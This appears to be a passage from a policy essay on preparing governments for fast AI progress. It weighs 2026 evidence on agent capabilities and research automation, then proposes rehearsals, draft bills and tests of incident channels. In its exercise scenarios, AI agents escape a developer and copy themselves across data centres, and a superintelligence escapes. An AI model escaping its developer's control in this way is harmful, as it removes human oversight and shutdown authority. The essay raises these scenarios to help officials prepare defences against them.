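The AI Futures Project shares several of these recommendations and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75 per cent allies. Resilience is no use after a failure that nobody survives, but early warnings and competent officials could help prevent one. A government that can't decide which side is right could reasonably start with the measures both support.

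### What 2026 has added

Events in 2026 have made it harder to believe that progress in AI methods is slow. Bengio and colleagues estimated that in February AI agents could reliably finish half-hour coding tasks. By December, agents often finished day-long ones. This comparison exaggerates the change, because "often" is a looser standard than "reliably". But if task length had been quadrupling every year, it would have grown from half an hour to only about an hour and a half by December. Claude Mythos Preview's improvement at attacking Firefox was also close to a jump, at least on that one test.

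Some forecasters have also shortened their timelines. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a participant reports that Christiano, who used to argue for a slow takeoff, now gives it only a 40 per cent chance. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. This is a second-hand report of one man's opinion, and even a slow takeoff would leave time for only one three-year cycle in those four years.

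There is less evidence that AI can take over AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the normal-technology researchers Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Bommasani, say they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and that they take self-improvement seriously. But they see "a growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones. In a July 2026 study, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

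Two questions are a small sample, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. The result is also stronger evidence against full automation than against a speed-up. If engineering takes up most of a research team's time, agents that do it well could make the team much faster while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. Kapoor and colleagues think human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They could be right about society as a whole even if a few AI companies moved much faster, and loss of control would probably begin at those companies.

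### Practice that fits into two years

A regulator with ten years can learn from the results of its own rules. One with only two years can still practise, but it has to learn mainly from rehearsals and from other people's incidents.

An emergency exercise takes a few days to run, but the preparation and follow-up can take years. South Korea's rehearsal just before Covid-19 relied on powers it had introduced years earlier, and the UK had not finished acting on its own exercises after more than three years. With little time left, an AI exercise should look for faults that officials can fix in weeks, such as an unclear legal power or an office with no weekend staff. Officials might imagine that AI agents have escaped from a developer and copied themselves to several data centres, then work out who can order the machines shut down and how soon.

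Legislators can also prepare bills before they have the votes to pass them. A draft takes little work, and they can revise it whenever a new model makes it out of date. If an incident opens a policy window, they will not have to start from nothing. However, the draft will contain mistakes, because no company has challenged it in court and no official has tried to enforce it. An expiry date in the law would limit the damage from those mistakes.

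Incident channels are even easier to test once they exist. The US and Chinese governments could send a fictitious report through theirs and find out within a day whether it reached anyone with the authority to act. New York could do the same with the office that will receive reports from developers. Officials can at least learn whom to call this way, though trust between rival governments takes much longer to build.

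Other kinds of practice need more time than a short timeline allows. Courts take years to settle what a new law means. Investigators learn by handling many cases, and young officials need a decade or more to reach senior posts. Treaties that grow out of earlier treaties take even longer, and the main nuclear institutions took about 25 years. In the earlier break-even example, practice built 10 units of skill. If two years built only one unit, practice could at best equal a direct effort worth one unit, even if all the skill lasted and transferred.

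Officials also need to rehearse the period before a failure that nobody could survive. An AI exercise that began after a superintelligence had escaped would start too late, as Exercise Cygnus did. The exercise should begin while the evidence is still ambiguous, perhaps with a small anomaly in a safety test just before a large training run, and require somebody to decide whether to halt the run. In some versions the anomaly should turn out to be harmless, so that the players also learn the consequences of a false alarm.

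OpenAI faced a real decision of this kind when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, though with clearer evidence than a regulator might have. An exercise can teach officials which questions to ask and how to issue the order, but it can't show whether they would issue it with billions of dollars and a race with China at stake. A regulator who refuses permission in an exercise loses nothing, and is tested in much the same way as Bob in his town.
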